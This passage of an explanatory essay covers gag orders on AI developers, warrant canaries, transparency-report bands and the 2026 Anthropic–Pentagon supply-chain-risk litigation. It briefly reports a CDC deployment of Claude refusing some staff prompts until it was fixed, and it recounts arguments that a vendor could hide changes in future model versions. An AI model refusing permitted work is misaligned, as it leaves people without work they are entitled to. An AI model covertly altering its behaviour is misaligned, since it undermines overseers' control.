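If the developer receives an NSL about the man, its lawyers and the engineer who exports his billing records can know. The chief executive has no automatic right to know. The company can tell her only if that is necessary to comply, and a routine export probably doesn't need her approval. If the lawyers want to contest the letter, they can reasonably argue that they must tell whoever decides whether the company goes to court, which could include the board if such decisions need its approval.

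A safety committee has a weaker claim to know about an NSL, because it plays no part in exporting billing records. It would have a better claim if a secret order required the developer to switch off a safeguard and the developer's rules gave the committee a vote on such changes. The government could answer that the engineers can make the change without a vote. A developer that wants its committee to vote should write that rule before any order arrives, since one written afterwards would look like a way around the gag.

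The company would need the FBI's permission to tell investors or outside evaluators about the letter, because neither helps it comply. An evaluator might test a model with its safeguards on and publish a favourable report while they were off for one agency's account. The developer would know the report was misleading but could not tell the evaluator why. Hiring the evaluator through a law firm might not help, because the exception for lawyers covers only legal advice or assistance about the letter.

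The FBI can ask the company to name everyone it has told, apart from its lawyers. The gag also applies to all the company's employees, so it appears to cover an engineer who finds the export by accident. She would not face the criminal penalty unless someone had notified her of the gag. Even fewer people would probably know about a classified FISA order, and directors without clearances might have to approve a lawsuit without reading the order.

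### Whether a false promise can stay online

Developers could obey a secret order without breaking many of their published promises, because those promises make an exception for legal duties or cover only what customers do. Flat statements of fact are harder, because an order could make them false. For example, a developer's website might say that it has never weakened a safeguard for a government, and a secret order might then force it to weaken one.

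If a secret order makes a company's public statement false, leaving the statement up could deceive customers and lead the Federal Trade Commission to act. Deleting it the day after the order arrives could reveal the order, which is what companies with warrant canaries intend. The gag provisions for national security letters, FISA orders and ordinary warrants don't mention statements made before the order, and no published ruling settles whether the duty of secrecy overrides the duty not to deceive customers. The immunity for companies that obey a Section 702 directive may not cover a false statement on a website.

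Wexler considers whether the government could also order a company to keep publishing a false statement. She argues that such an order would have to pass strict scrutiny, and that a company might defeat it even where an ordinary gag would be valid. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit was unsympathetic to a milder version of this complaint. CREDO and Cloudflare had objected that reporting totals in ranges that included zero forced companies to suggest they might have received no letters, and the judges declined to "quibble" over the ranges. But those ranges were only vague, while the sentence about safeguards would be false. The government would also struggle to show that it needed the false statement, since it could let the company remove the sentence without explanation.

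A developer in this position could ask for that. The FBI can permit extra disclosures about an NSL, and a judge who reviews the gag can attach "conditions appropriate to the circumstances". Even if the request failed, a record of it might help the company if customers sued after the order became public. The company could also avoid the problem by promising from the start not to weaken safeguards "unless the law requires it". That promise would remain true whatever order arrived, so readers could not use it to tell whether the company had received one.

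## Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a statement a company publishes regularly to say that it has received no secret demand. The company plans to stop publishing the statement if it receives one, because the statement would then be false. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners carried underground, which fell ill from carbon monoxide before the miners did.

### How a canary works

The online backup company rsync.net publishes a simple warrant canary every week. rsync.net's *Warrant Canary* (2025) gives the date and states that nobody has ever served a warrant on the company or its staff, or searched its sites in Denver, Zurich, Hong Kong and Fremont. It also includes the latest news headlines and baseball scores, which show that the company did not write the statement far in advance. The company signs the message with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can use the matching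 public key to check that the text came from the key's holder and that nobody has changed it since.

Readers also need to know when to expect the next statement. VeraCrypt (2026), a disk encryption project, dated its canary 28 October and planned to publish the next one before the end of November. It told readers to take note if no new canary appeared by then or if the list of statements changed without a plausible explanation. Riseup, an email service for activists, signs its canary on the first day of February, May, August and November.

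If a secret order arrives, the company lets the date pass without renewing the statement, or publishes its next report without the sentence. Readers notice the omission and infer that something has happened. The signature doesn't help if the company signs a false statement, and rsync.net acknowledges that someone could force it to do so.

### Whether a company may remove one

The usual legal theory is that the government can sometimes order a company to stay silent but cannot order it to lie. EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* explains that a gag takes effect only when the demand arrives, and that no US law stops a company from listing demands it has not received. Once an order makes that statement false, the company relies on the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech. New Hampshire, for example, could not make its citizens display "Live Free or Die" on their license plates.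 Courts have upheld some compelled statements, such as certain cigarette warnings, but have tended to require that they be true. EFF knew of no case in which a court had upheld compelled false speech.

The government has defended NSL gags by saying that they cover only information the company learned from the government. Wexler argues that a company with a canary was already speaking on the subject before the FBI contacted it, so the gag interrupts speech that the government did not prompt. Wexler also doubts that the government could show it needs a false canary when it already lets companies report demands in ranges. The government could reply that switching from years of "none" to a range would reveal the first order.

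Part of Wexler's argument has weakened since 2014. She expected canaries to help most if courts reviewed compelled lies more strictly than ordinary gags. The Ninth Circuit has since applied strict scrutiny to NSL gags and upheld them. Wexler thought that if gags survived strict scrutiny, compelled false canaries probably would too.

Many lawyers reject the theory at an earlier step, because they regard removing the canary as a disclosure. *How Reddit Strongly Hinted It Received a Secret Surveillance Order* (Meyer, 2016) quotes Moxie Marlinspike, a co-creator of the Signal messaging app, who said that every lawyer he had asked thought removing a canary would probably have the same legal consequences as announcing the order. Companies make this argument easier when they explain their canaries. First Look Media told readers in The Intercept (2015), which it owned, that it planned not to renew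 its statement if it received a secret demand. A judge could reasonably treat its later silence as a disclosure, because it had told readers in advance what silence would mean. But without such an explanation, readers might not know what the silence meant.

No US court has settled the question. Technically Private's *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you* finds no meaningful American test case, perhaps partly because prosecuting a company over a canary would confirm that it had received an order. EFF advises companies to ask a court for permission to stop publishing, and to publish each statement a few months after the period it covers so that the court has time to rule. A company that follows this advice would warn its users months late, or not at all if the court refused.

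Australia has banned canaries for some kinds of demand. Its interception law (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) makes it a crime to disclose the "existence or nonexistence" of a journalist information warrant, which agencies need before they search a journalist's phone and internet records for a source. The penalty is up to two years in prison. The same wording applies to many official authorisations to obtain telecommunications data. Saying that no such warrant exists is therefore an offence, so a company could not lawfully publish the canary. For this reason, The Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* recommends legal advice before publishing one.

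### The coded payments in Israel's cloud contract

A customer with enough bargaining power may try to arrange a private warning. *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret 'wink' to sidestep legal orders* (Davies and Abraham, The Guardian, 2025) reported that Israel's cloud contract with the two companies provided for one. If a foreign court or investigator obtained Israeli data and barred the company from saying so, the company was to pay the Israeli government an amount that identified the country by its telephone code, so 1,000 shekels meant the United States (+1) and 3,900 meant Italy (+39). If the gag order prohibited even that signal, the company was to pay 100,000 shekels.

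Amazon replied that it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality duties under binding orders. Google denied that it would evade its legal obligations in the United States or elsewhere. There is no public evidence that either company made such a payment.

Such a payment would be harder to defend in an American court than a missing canary. The company would have to make the payment after the order arrived, so it could not argue that it had merely stayed silent. The arrangement also would not help the public, because only the Israeli government would receive the warning, and a chatbot subscriber has no way to negotiate for anything similar.

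### What happened when canaries disappeared

In its first transparency report, in 2013, Apple said it had never received an order under Section 215, the provision behind the bulk telephone orders, and would expect to challenge one. In September 2014 reporters noticed that the line was gone. Techdirt's *Did Apple Keep Or Remove Its Warrant Canary Concerning PATRIOT Act Requests?* (2014) pointed to a new sentence saying Apple had received no orders "for bulk data", which left room for a narrower Section 215 order. MacSurfer carried a different explanation, that Apple had changed its format to fit new government reporting rules. Wexler also thinks this was probably a false alarm. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian concluded that a canary has to stay in the same place and use the same words.

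Reddit removed its canary more cleanly. According to Engadget (2016), Reddit stated in its earlier report that it had received no such demand as of 29 January 2015, then omitted the statement from its next report, published on 31 March 2016. When users asked why, chief executive Steve Huffman wrote that he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other". Most observers concluded that Reddit had received an order, and they were probably right. But as the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* (2016), nobody could tell whether it affected one user or millions, or whether Reddit was fighting it. He could think of nothing useful for the public to do with the information.

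The public eventually learned why Riseup's canary lapsed. The canary had covered a great deal, including a claim, quoted by The Intercept (2016), that Riseup had "never disclosed any user communications to any third party". Riseup missed its quarterly update late in 2016. In February 2017 Riseup (2017) explained that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants after exhausting its legal options, and that a gag order had kept it from revealing them. One warrant concerned the contact address of a gang that extorted money by flooding websites with traffic, and the other an account used for ransomware. The missing update had correctly signalled a secret order, but many activists had feared something much worse than two extortion investigations.

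Riseup then rewrote its *Canary Statement*, which no longer mentions gag orders or national security letters. It now says that the service controls all its own infrastructure, has not disclosed its private encryption keys and has "not been forced to modify our system" to let outsiders in. Riseup explains that the old version had frightened users over minor events. The drawback is that Riseup could now hand over one user's records under a secret order and still truthfully renew its canary.

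In other cases, it never became clear why a canary disappeared. When the canary of SpiderOak, an encrypted storage company, disappeared in 2018, the company said the canary had merely changed. In *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, Schneier (2018) thought the company had either received an order it had to hide or misunderstood how canaries work, and wrote that "no one knows" which.

EFF and four partners had by then stopped tracking canaries. Their project, Canary Watch, tracked eleven canaries at first and almost seventy when it closed in 2016. EFF presented the closure as the natural end of a successful project, but described many problems. Companies updated their canaries days or weeks late, moved them to new addresses or changed the grammar. Some canaries vanished and later came back unchanged. Almost every one had its own format, so software could not monitor them reliably. NLnet's *Canarytail*,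 a grant page from a Dutch foundation that funds internet projects, records that later work to standardise canaries did not take place as planned.

### How much a missing canary proves

A missing canary is weaker evidence of a secret order when canaries often disappear for other reasons. Suppose 1,000 companies have canaries and 100 of them receive a secret order in a given year. Suppose 90 of those 100 remove their canaries, and 5% of the other 900, or 45 companies, lose theirs through carelessness or a website redesign. Then 90 of the 135 missing canaries, about 67%, reflect a real order, while 10 of the 865 canaries still in place, about 1%, belong to companies that received one.

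If lawyers persuade most of the 100 companies that received orders to leave the statement up, and only 30 remove it, then 75 canaries are missing in total, and only 40% of those were removed because of an order. Of the 925 that survive, 70 are false, or about 8%, which is only slightly below the 10% chance of an order that readers would have assumed without any canary.

| Chance of an order | Companies with an order that remove the canary | Companies without an order that lose it | Chance of an order if the canary is gone | Chance of an order if it remains |
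|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 91% | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.1% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates, but they show why Soghoian's advice matters. If companies without an order lost their canaries only 1% of the time, about nine in ten missing canaries would indicate a real order. If orders are rare and the accident rate is 5%, most missing canaries are false alarms.

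Repeated renewals of a canary are less reassuring than they seem. If a company decided on its lawyers' advice to keep publishing its canary after receiving an order, it would probably do so every week, so 52 renewals would be hardly better evidence than one.

### A canary for a use restriction

No major AI developer appears to publish a warrant canary, though users have asked for them. In *Warrant Canary*, a post on the feedback page of the AI chat service Venice, a user proposes a statement, drafted with the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, that Venice has never given user data to any third party, including governments. A single routine subpoena could make that statement false, and Venice would then have the same trouble as Riseup.

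A canary about safeguards could last longer than one about demands for records, because orders to change a model are probably much rarer. *Warrant Canary* (2026), from the data company Sayari, shows what a broader statement might look like. It makes ten declarations, including that Sayari has not changed its encryption standards under government compulsion and has not taken part in any mass surveillance programme. It expires after 90 days unless the company renews it.

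An AI developer might begin with "we have not been ordered to alter a safeguard", but this is too vague. The sentence would have stayed true when Anthropic trained a stricter classifier for Fable 5 under government pressure, because the Commerce Department's letter had not ordered that change. "Alter" also includes making a safeguard stricter, which is not what most readers would want a warning about. And an official who simply asks for a change has not ordered one. Sayari deals with this problem in one of its declarations by including "informal requests". A better version might read:

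> Between 1 July and 30 September, no government ordered or asked us to weaken or switch off a safeguard on any model or for any account, and we did not do so for any government, except as listed on our public exceptions page.

The exceptions page is necessary because some developers already loosen their rules for selected agencies, and without the page they could not truthfully publish the canary. If a developer made an exception that it could not list, it would have to withdraw the canary.

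The dates let the developer use the canary more than once. A company that says it has "never" received an order can give only one warning, and a minor order in 2026 would leave it with no way to signal a serious one in 2027. A developer whose statement covers a single quarter can publish it again after a quarter without an order. The developer could also publish separate sentences about classifiers, trained refusals and model weights, so that readers would know which had changed. But the more precisely a missing sentence describes an order, the more easily the government could argue that removing it was a disclosure.

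The person who signs the canary may not know that it is false, because a gag order might stop the engineers who switched off a safeguard from saying so. Sayari's declarations are made only "to the best of our knowledge". A developer could give the signing key to its general counsel, who would probably see any order that reached the company. It could also require the engineers who control the safeguards to confirm the statement each quarter. An engineer under a gag order could then decline to confirm it without giving a reason, though her colleagues would probably guess why. Neither measure would help if the government served the order on a cloud host that could make the change without the developer.

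Wexler describes a technical check that doesn't depend on anyone's signature. A service could automatically warn users whenever someone opened their data, and an outside firm could regularly open test accounts' data to confirm that the warning still worked. Outsiders could similarly send a model requests it should refuse. They would notice if the developer had removed a safeguard for everyone, but not if it had done so only for one suspect or one agency, because their own accounts would behave normally.

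A canary that covered only orders would miss classified contracts, which developers enter voluntarily. The version above also covers voluntary actions, but the developer could not list a classified exception on a public page. It would have to withdraw the canary, and the government might treat the withdrawal as revealing the contract. If the agency's own engineers later switched off a safeguard on their secret network, the developer might never find out and could renew the canary in good faith.

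## Transparency reports and what their numbers show

At best, readers can infer from a missing canary that a company has probably received a secret demand. A transparency report is a company's regular count of the demands it received for user data and how often it handed data over. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one for each half-year, with exact figures for ordinary subpoenas and warrants. For national security demands, US law lets a company under a gag publish only a range, such as 0-249, called a reporting band.

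### The 2014 settlement and the four formats

The bands came out of a negotiation that began within days of Snowden's first leaks. According to EFF, Google asked the government on 11 June 2013 for permission to publish totals and petitioned the FISC a week later. Yahoo, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Facebook filed similar motions. That summer the government offered to let the companies publish either one total for all criminal and national security demands, in bands of 1,000, or exact criminal figures with a band for NSLs and nothing about FISA. Neither format showed how much FISA surveillance a company was assisting.

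In January 2014 the companies dropped their cases in return for better reporting terms, which Deputy Attorney General James Cole set out in a letter attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014). They could report FISA orders and NSLs in separate bands of 1,000, or all of them combined in bands of 250. The department added that these terms also limited "other similarly situated companies", which had taken no part in the talks.

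Congress turned the settlement into law in 2015 and added two more formats. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets a company choose one of the four.

| Band width | What the company reports | How often | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | NSLs, FISA demands for content, and other FISA demands, each separately | Twice a year | None for NSLs, about six months for FISA |
| 500 | The same three categories | Twice a year | The same |
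| 250 | One combined total | Twice a year | None |
| 100 | One combined total | Once a year | One year |

In every format, the company also reports how many "customer selectors" (accounts or other identifiers) the government targeted, using bands of the same width. A company that chooses narrower bands can disclose less about the type of demand, and one that chooses the narrowest must also wait a year before publishing the figures. OpenAI reports in bands of 250, Anthropic in bands of 100 and Apple in bands of 500.

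The two wider formats have an extra delay for new products. When a company receives its first FISA order for a particular service, it must leave that order out of its reports for 540 days. Cole's letter contained a two-year version of this rule and explained that publication would reveal previously unknown collection from a platform. A large technology company using these formats could receive a first order for its AI assistant and omit it for a year and a half, unless the assistant counted as "an enhancement to or iteration of" an existing product. The statute applies no such delay to the formats OpenAI and Anthropic use.

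### What AI developers report

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has the company's newest figures, which cover the first half of 2026. The table compares them with figures from several earlier reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. "Account records" means details such as names, email addresses and payment information, and "content" means prompts, replies and files.

| Company | Period | Requests for account records | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
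|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenAI | July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Both kinds of request to OpenAI grew about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. OpenAI doesn't publish user numbers with its request counts, so readers can't tell how much of the growth came from an increase in users. The totals are still small for a service of its size. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 299 ordinary requests, while Microsoft received 5,587 from US law enforcement for consumer data alone.

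In that half-year OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of the requests for account records, 83% of those for content, and one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for 7 of the 20 requests it received for records and for both requests for content. A low rate may mean that the company objected to requests, or only that it had no matching accounts, and neither company reports these cases separately. The account totals aren't comparable either, because OpenAI counts accounts whose data it disclosed, whereas Anthropic apparently counts every account named in a request. Anthropic also lists seven preservation requests, which ask a company to keep an account's data while the agency obtains a warrant or subpoena. OpenAI's table has no row for these.

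For national security demands, OpenAI reported 0-249 requests affecting 0-249 accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic reported 0-99 of each for all of 2024. Because of the one-year delay, it can't publish its 2025 figure until the end of December 2026. If the government served a secret demand on Anthropic during their dispute in early 2026, that demand could not be counted in a published range before the end of 2027. Anthropic has also been slow to publish figures on ordinary government requests. On 23 July 2026, it updated its transparency page with 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of the year, but its latest report on government requests still covered the second half of 2025.

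Larger companies mostly report figures for the whole business. Google's *Global requests for user information* covers its services together, though Google reports separately on business customers of its cloud. An independent compilation of its data, *Google User Data Requests*, lists breakdowns by country and type of legal process but none for an AI product. A warrant for someone's conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot, would therefore be indistinguishable from a request for Gmail data. Companies can sort requests by product. Microsoft, for example, reported that none of its 94 disclosures about business customers in the second half of 2025 involved content from Azure, its cloud platform, but it did not say how many involved Copilot, its AI assistant.

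### What 0-249 rules out

Two developers can publish the same line even if one received no national security demands in six months and the other received 249. They can also publish the same line if one received a single NSL for a billing address and the other received a Section 702 directive covering 200 accounts.

The number of accounts affected is more informative than the number of orders. In the first half of 2025, Apple received between 500 and 999 FISA orders for content, affecting between 75,500 and 75,999 accounts. In the second half of 2022, Microsoft reported 0-499 such orders and at least 20,500 accounts. OpenAI could not honestly have reported 0-249 accounts for late 2025 if it had been sending the NSA data from thousands of individually targeted accounts, so that band rules out targeted collection on the scale that Apple and Microsoft have reported.

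A low national security figure in a transparency report may not rule out a search of everyone's chats. Under the statute, the figure is the number of selectors the government targeted. A company might count a search like Yahoo's 2015 email scan as one selector, or as none if the search term did not identify a customer. Figures for ordinary legal requests have the same weakness. OpenAI would presumably count the ChatGPT warrant of 2025 as one request and one account, however many chats it searched to find the user.

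The reported number also depends on how a company counts. Apple counted every individual request until the end of 2017, and it reported at least 16,005 national security requests for the second half of that year. It then switched to counting orders and letters, and its bands for the next half-year added up to at most 1,497, even though it reported more affected accounts. OpenAI reports the "process" it received, which sounds like Apple's newer method, but it doesn't explain whether its figure includes accounts that the government added to a directive from an earlier period. Microsoft does include these, because it counts FISA orders that it received or that were active during the period.

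Bands are much more useful when the numbers are large. Apple's latest band for FISA content gives the number of accounts to within 1%, and its reports show that the number has grown more than fivefold since early 2018. In 2013 Apple reported two bands of 0-249, as OpenAI did in 2025. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, complains that large companies negotiated the bands with the Justice Department and that the bands obscure the truth for small companies. Twitter sued to publish exact figures, with Automattic's support, but lost.

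Automattic partly gets around this by writing "None" in its table for every half-year in which it received no demands. EFF pointed out that neither of the 2014 options let a company state that it had received no NSLs, but the statute restricts only what companies may publish about demands they are gagged from discussing. For the second half of 2016 Automattic wrote 0-249, so a reader can infer that at least one demand arrived. For some other periods it gives 1-249 or 2-249, probably because the government has lifted the gag on one or two letters and Automattic can now count them openly.

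By the same reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic have probably each received at least one order, since they could otherwise have written "none". This evidence is fairly weak, because a careful lawyer would advise a new company to publish the band from the start. Switching from "none" to a band later would signal that an order had arrived, as a missing warrant canary does. Anthropic reported 0-99 even for 2023, the year it first released Claude to the public, which is consistent with such caution.

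### The government's own figures

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes national totals every April. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that the agencies targeted 349,823 people or groups under Section 702 in 2025, up 20% from 291,824 in 2024. The FISC issued three Section 702 orders that year. In one, the court refused to approve a new programme on drug trafficking until the agencies tightened their rules on Americans' information, and in another it approved the revised version. By contrast, the agencies had 606 targets under the parts of FISA that require a judge to find probable cause for each one. The FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 NSLs a year from 2023 to 2025.

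ODNI counts a person with several known accounts as one target, but if analysts haven't linked the accounts, it counts each one separately. Companies count accounts, so nobody can subtract their figures from the official total to find out who received the rest.

ODNI does not break down its total by company or type of service, so the best available estimate of how many targets used a chatbot comes from comparing that total with the companies' own reports. Even if OpenAI's band for late 2025 represented 249 separate Section 702 targets, they would make up less than 0.1% of the year's total. Unless OpenAI counts in an unusual way, the agencies had barely begun to target its users individually under Section 702. The agencies could also have collected the same chats through a cloud host, and the demand would then belong in the host's figures.

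govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets out what the government must publish. The annual totals do not have to include an estimate of how many Americans' messages the agencies collect from foreign targets' accounts, which is the number that matters most in the dispute over Section 702.

### What nobody counts

Neither set of figures includes orders for technical assistance. ODNI counts only the FISC orders that grant or deny the government's applications, not those directing a provider to give technical assistance. If the court ordered a developer to switch off a classifier for the suspected spy's account, ODNI's total would not change. The developer might count the underlying surveillance order in a band, but readers could not tell from that band that it had also altered its software.

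The public might learn of such an order in two other ways. Since 2024 the federal courts' administrative office has had to report each time the FISA courts use their contempt powers, so if a company held out as long as Yahoo threatened to, the dispute might show up in those reports. The government must also review significant FISC opinions for release, and finish each review within 180 days of starting it. It can withhold an opinion to protect national security, but it then has to publish a summary of the legal point. A ruling that FISA lets the government force a developer to change its safeguards would almost certainly be significant enough to require this review.

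Developers' transparency reports also omit government pressure unrelated to user data. For example, the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not request anyone's records and fits none of the categories in Anthropic's report.

The reports also omit agencies' use of AI under contract. The Washington Times (2025) reported in June that national security agencies were already using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for classified work. Such use involves no demand for Anthropic's data, and the agencies may not need a legal order to obtain the records they analyse. MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) summarises a brief in which the American Civil Liberties Union and others argue that agencies "lawfully" gather Americans' data in bulk by buying it. ODNI's totals cover only the use of particular legal powers, so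 they exclude these purchases. Mass analysis of purchased data is one of the main concerns behind developers' surveillance bans, and it could grow enormously without changing any figure in these reports.

### Figures developers could add

Cole's letter let companies publish their figures for criminal demands "subject to no restrictions", so developers can say much more about these demands than they do. The most useful addition would be the number of demands that came with a secrecy order. Microsoft received 1,465 such orders in the second half of 2022, attached to 28% of the US demands it received. Developers could also list wiretap orders separately, as Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* does, to show whether police are reading prompts as people type them. If they also counted reverse prompt warrants separately and gave the number of users whose chats they searched, they would reveal searches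 that now look like one request for one account.

A developer can also state in one sentence whether its count includes accounts added under older directives. This would make the national security band easier to interpret. According to BetaNews' *Microsoft transparency report reveals first National Security Letter*, Microsoft once mistakenly reported 1,000-1,499 FISA orders for content, about twice as many as before, and then issued a correction. A developer could also follow Automattic in asking a court to review the gag on every NSL it receives. Each gag the court lifted would let the developer raise the bottom of its band.

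A developer could publish how many times governments asked it to weaken or switch off a safeguard, and how often it agreed. It could also report how many government customers have exceptions to its usage policy, and in how many deployments it cannot see what the model does. No reporting band applies to these figures, but classification rules and contract terms might restrict them, so the developer would have to say that the report omits anything it is legally barred from disclosing.

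A developer would need the government's consent to publish a separate count of secret orders for technical work, because none of the four formats has a place for it. The statute allows a company and the government to agree on a different "time, form, or manner" of publication. Officials would probably object that reporting even one such order would reveal a new capability. A developer could offer to wait 540 days before publishing the count, the delay Congress already accepts for the first order on a new product.

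## Use restrictions in classified government contracts

When a government customer runs a model on a classified network, the developer may have little besides its contract to prevent forbidden uses. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made public unusually good evidence about such a contract.

### What Anthropic could see

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using the Claude Gov models in March 2025 through other companies' platforms. Anthropic gave the department looser terms than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms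 had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Judge Rita Lin described how the two bans worked in practice, and the government did not dispute the facts. The policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Once Anthropic had supplied a model to the department or a main contractor, it had no direct view of how the department used the model and could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a tool that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the tool could not block anything.

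If an analyst had used Claude Gov to map the daily movements of everyone in an American city, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it. There is no public evidence that the department did this. Anthropic never reported a violation, but that is not much reassurance because it had no way to look for one.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the case record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, still cited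 the episode as a reason to distrust the company. A developer that can't see into a classified network has to rely on asking how its technology is used there.

### The negotiations and the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not prevent the uses that worried him most. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

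Much of the argument about surveillance concerned data that anyone can buy. The New York Times reported that Michael wanted Anthropic to let the government collect and analyze commercial bulk data on Americans, such as locations and web browsing. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use the technology on the commercial data. If that report is accurate, Anthropic's ban was narrower than it sounded, because FISA material can include Americans' messages to foreign targets.

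Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, and said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. It said it would prefer to keep serving the department with the two safeguards in place, and offered to help if the department chose to switch suppliers.

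The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter that same day.

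### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had based the designations on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the department exclude a supplier from national security systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly. Anthropic challenged the first designation before Judge Lin in San Francisco, but it had to challenge the second in the D.C. Circuit because Congress gave that court sole authority to review decisions under the 2018 act.

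Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remained in force while both cases continued.

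On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Michael's memo, the only analysis behind the designation, said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also held that the government had denied Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms.

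The memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government offered no evidence that this was possible, and it later dropped that argument and argued instead that Anthropic could hide something in a future version. But the department tests each version before using it and decides when to install a new one. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

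On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old version indefinitely.

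Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because he thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. He also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since been able to respond and had failed to change Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought it covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

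The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The courts do disagree about why the government acted, and each is partly right. Anthropic's refusal explains why the department stopped buying from it, but not why Hegseth barred military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, an order the government later admitted had no basis in statute.

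The department had a reasonable concern about relying on a vendor that could refuse some uses. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some of its staff's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court's majority worried that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, objected to a contractor "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

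That argument is a clearer reason to choose another vendor than to call Anthropic a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao described the technology as a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description would apply equally to any model that replaced Claude.

The majority's reasoning also counts against developers that use technical safeguards to enforce their restrictions. Anthropic could show that it was not a saboteur because it had no control over the model after delivery, but that also meant it could not enforce its bans. A developer could enforce a ban on mass surveillance by training its model to refuse or by keeping a classifier running to block it. But the developer would then have more power to "deny" the product's function, and so would fit the majority's definition of a risk better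 than Anthropic did.

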